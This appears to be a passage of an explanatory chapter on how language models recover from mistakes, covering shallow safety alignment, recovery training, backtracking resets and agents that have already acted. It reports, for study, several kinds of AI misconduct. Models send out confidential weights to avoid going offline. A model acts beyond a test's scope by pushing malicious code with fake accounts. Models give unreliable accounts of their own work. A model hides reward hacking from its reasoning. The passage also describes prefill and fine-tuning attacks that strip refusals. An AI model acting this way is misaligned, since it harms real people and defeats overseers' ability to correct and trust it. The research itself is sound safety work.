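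On-policy distillation needs a capable teacher and access to that teacher's token probabilities, but it doesn't need a checkable result. The teacher must also be good at continuing from the student's mistakes, which is a different skill from solving the problem from the beginning. A laboratory training its strongest model may have no better model to use as a teacher.

PivotOPD and supervised training on corrections need someone or something to recognize the mistake. Hindsight makes this easier, because the teacher in PivotOPD sees how the attempt ended before it looks for the error. In 77.8 percent of failed ALFWorld attempts, at least one of the turns it picked was within one turn of the first true pivotal mistake. PivotOPD also needs an environment that can return to the state after the mistake, so the student can practise from there. Software can reset a simulated kitchen or a code repository,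 but it can't take back an email an agent has sent.

The teacher doesn't always have to be stronger than the student. When He and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter student pick out its own mistakes and name the better actions, PivotOPD still outperformed the other methods they tried under the same restriction. Its success rate in the online shop stayed within five points of the rate with a stronger teacher, but on the household tasks it was about ten points lower.

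## Does safety training hold once a model has begun to go wrong?

A language model can go wrong by starting to help with something harmful, as well as by making a calculation error. Developers try to prevent this with *safety training*, the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Much of this training has the model imitate a careful assistant whose answers to such requests open with a refusal. Those answers almost never start with harmful advice and then stop, so the model gets little training in how to recover once it has begun a harmful answer.

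In principle, a model can easily recover from this kind of mistake. After writing ten harmful words, it can still refuse at the eleventh, usually with little damage done.

### How deep does a refusal go?

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where safety training changes a model's behavior. They compared the pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models, with the chat versions that had gone through safety training. They gave both versions 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from another model, and calculated at every token of the answer

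difference at token k = KL(chat model's probabilities ‖ pretrained model's probabilities)

where both models have read the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from earlier sections. The difference was large at the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the rest of it much as the pretrained model did. Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment*.

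Shallow training can still do well on an ordinary test, because the probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful first token) · P(the rest, given that token)

Suppose safety training cuts the probability that a model produces the first token of a harmful answer from 0.5 to 0.0001, but leaves the probability that it completes the answer after that token at 0.9. The model now almost never gives the harmful answer on its own, but if something else supplies the first token, it still completes the answer nine times in ten.

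The chat version of Llama began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 percent of its answers to the harmful requests. Such openings greatly reduce harmful answers even in a model with no safety training. The pretrained Llama answered 68.6 percent of the requests harmfully, but when the researchers started its answers with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1 and 16.4 percent, depending on the phrase.

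Reinforcement learning doesn't fill this gap, even though it trains the model on its own answers (on-policy data). Qi and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely writes a harmful opening, so it gets almost no penalties for what would follow one. If it writes a harmful opening for one in 10,000 harmful requests, then 100,000 practice answers to such requests contain about ten examples. The attentive driver's recording similarly lacked examples of recovering from mistakes.

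Fine-tuning can also easily undo shallow safety training. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples. Within six updates, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent, and the probabilities of the first few tokens changed the most. In another test, they strongly penalized changes to the probabilities of the first five tokens and only weakly penalized changes for later tokens. The same kind of fine-tuning then produced a harmful answer rate of 4.6 percent, compared with 88.9 percent without the penalty.

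### Examples that turn from harm to refusal

To make the protection reach further into an answer, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 *safety recovery examples*, each combining a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and a refusal. The shift to the refusal is abrupt, and the researchers note that the resulting text isn't coherent, so human writers would be unlikely to produce it. During training, the refusal directly followed the request half the time and came after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. For these examples, only the refusal counted toward the loss. The researchers also included harmless requests with the model's original answers to preserve its ordinary behavior.

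They then tested the chat model by starting its answers with harmful text of different lengths.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Harmful answers, original chat model | Harmful answers, after recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The divergence from the pretrained model also rose at later tokens, so the training changed the model's behavior deeper into an answer. General helpfulness fell slightly, with judges preferring the model's answers to a fixed rival's 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. But the test openings closely resembled those used in training, and further fine-tuning on harmful examples could still break the model's safeguards.

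Newer training methods also change later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared training in stages with standard training on pairs of better and worse answers. On average across three models, the staged method suppressed unsafe tokens between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method did.

A model may continue a harmful answer even though its activations already mark the answer as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted answers at different points with the marker that normally begins an assistant's turn. The activations at this marker distinguished harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answers got longer, while the activations at the answers' own tokens distinguished them much less clearly. This resembles the self-correction blind spot, where the word "Wait" prompted models to make corrections they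 were already able to make.

### Discarding the answer and starting again

A refusal in the middle of an answer still leaves the harmful opening in place. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token when an answer turns unsafe. The model then writes a new answer, and the software deletes the first attempt and the token before the user sees the response. The model can still read the first attempt while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

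The training had two stages. In the first, the model saw a request and the start of an unsafe answer, and learned to produce the reset token followed by a safe answer. In the second, it learned from pairs of answers. In some pairs, both answers began unsafely, and the better one reset while the worse one continued without resetting. In others, the better answer was safe throughout, and the worse one reset unnecessarily and became unsafe.

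The first stage, imitating recoveries, achieved little by itself. On requests meant to test safety, Llama-3-8B reset in 0.2 percent of its answers after that stage and in 49.9 percent after the second, which trained it on comparisons between answers that recover and answers that don't. Qi and colleagues got good results from imitation alone, but they started from a model that already refused reliably and supplied the harmful openings themselves.

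The table compares models trained with and without resets, using the same data and both stages of training.

| Harmful results | Gemma-2-2B, no resets | Gemma-2-2B, resets | Llama-3-8B, no resets | Llama-3-8B, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| One randomly sampled answer | 25.2% | 7.6% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
| At least one of ten sampled answers | over 80% | 39% | 66% | 16% |
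| After a supplied opening that agrees to help | 50.4% | 11.6% | 85.0% | 2.6% |

The advantage was largest when the model was most likely to start badly. Deliberate attacks still worked fairly often. Against the most effective one, Llama gave harmful answers 37 percent of the time with resets and 84 percent without them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack's prompts were too different from anything in training. If so, a model that has learned to recover can still fail to do so in situations unlike those it was trained on.

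Resets also happened when they weren't needed. On the safety tests, resets delayed the first visible word by about a second on average, but the models almost never reset on ordinary requests. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) points out that a full restart is wasteful if only one sentence in several pages is at fault. Its method goes back to the faulty passage and replaces it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model name the type of violation and then state how far to go back.

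### Could the examples teach harmful openings?

Training a model on harmful openings might teach it to write them, just as Pomerleau feared that a network would learn to swerve. In the grid experiment from the first section, models trained on a novice's routes copied the novice's mistakes. To keep a model from learning to write harmful openings, Qi's and Zhang's teams both left them out of the loss in supervised training.

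The second stage of Zhang's training needs a different argument, because it compares whole answers. It tries to increase

margin = log(P(better) / P₀(better)) − log(P(worse) / P₀(worse))

where P is the model's probability for an answer and P₀ is its probability before this stage. When both answers start with the same harmful opening, the opening's probability appears in both terms and cancels. The pair therefore doesn't directly reward the opening. It doesn't discourage it either, as an ordinary pair of a safe and an unsafe answer would.

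The results give little sign that the models learned to start answers harmfully. When Zhang and colleagues made the reset token much less likely, Llama's rate of harmful answers doubled to about 3 percent, still below the 5.2 percent of the model trained without resets. If Llama had learned harmful openings, its rate should have risen above 5.2 percent once it could no longer reset freely, although some remaining resets may have kept the rate down. Qi's recovery-trained model also gave fewer harmful answers when attackers had to get it to write the opening itself. Attacks that changed the sampling settings produced harmful answers to 11.3 percent of requests, down from 54.9 percent before that training. Both teams left the harmful openings out of the supervised loss, so these results don't show that training on them directly would be safe.

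### Agents that have already acted

A reset doesn't undo what an agent has already done, so an agent that has begun to do harm needs to stop, tell someone what it did and repair what it can.

Some tests check whether a model will stop partway through harmful behavior. Researchers show it a record in which the assistant has already taken seriously harmful actions, and let it continue. They insert the harmful turns themselves, so a model may stop because it can tell that it didn't write them. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) asked several models after such a test whether they had written those turns. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said no 88 percent of the time.

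Declining to continue someone else's misconduct is probably easier for a model than stopping its own, because models are much better at correcting other people's errors than their own. A model that stops in this test might therefore not stop after its own misconduct. Wang and colleagues could not run the same test on the models' own misconduct, because examples are hard to obtain.

Models give unreliable accounts of what they have done. On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim authorship of successful work than of unsuccessful work, and an agent with this tendency may not report its own failures.

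A model that has chosen a harmful action may also carry it out when it could still change course. In one example from *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a model has the goal of avoiding ten minutes offline, which it can achieve only by sending confidential model weights to an outsider. The model first chooses an option, then acts, and the prompt states that both actions remain open whatever it chose. It chose the harmful option in 24 of 30 runs and carried it out in all 24. However, the prompt described the transfer as fictional, and the model might simply have preferred the harmful option at both steps.

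In a July 2026 incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but had left the model's internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

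Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it stated that an attack would harm real people. The investigators found similar behavior in models from other companies.

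After these and other incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (Anthropic, *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026). Newer models behaved better in the recreated test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause is better training or the models' awareness of being tested. That question affects most tests of this kind. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, and that Anthropic says little about how it changed the model's behavior.

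### Removing the sign and keeping the error

Training that penalizes a visible sign of misconduct can remove the sign without changing the conduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google involving *reward hacking*, in which a model takes shortcuts to score well without doing the task as intended. Google accidentally applied a penalty for these shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as its work. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

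The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The 61 percent measures how often words related to hacking appeared. Over the same training run, features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. If shortcuts rose by that much, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number taken silently rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who judged the training by the model's written reasoning would have seen a large improvement.

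A simple example shows why this can happen. Suppose an honest attempt gets a reward of 0.6 on average, a shortcut gets 1, and mentioning the shortcut lowers the reward by 0.5. A shortcut that the model mentions then gets 0.5, less than an honest attempt, while one it doesn't mention still gets 1. Training therefore favors taking the shortcut without mentioning it over making an honest attempt.

Google's evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any released model. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The penalty could also make a model worse at recovering from its mistakes, because it discourages the words a model might use to correct itself, such as "this is a shortcut, so I should go back and do it properly."
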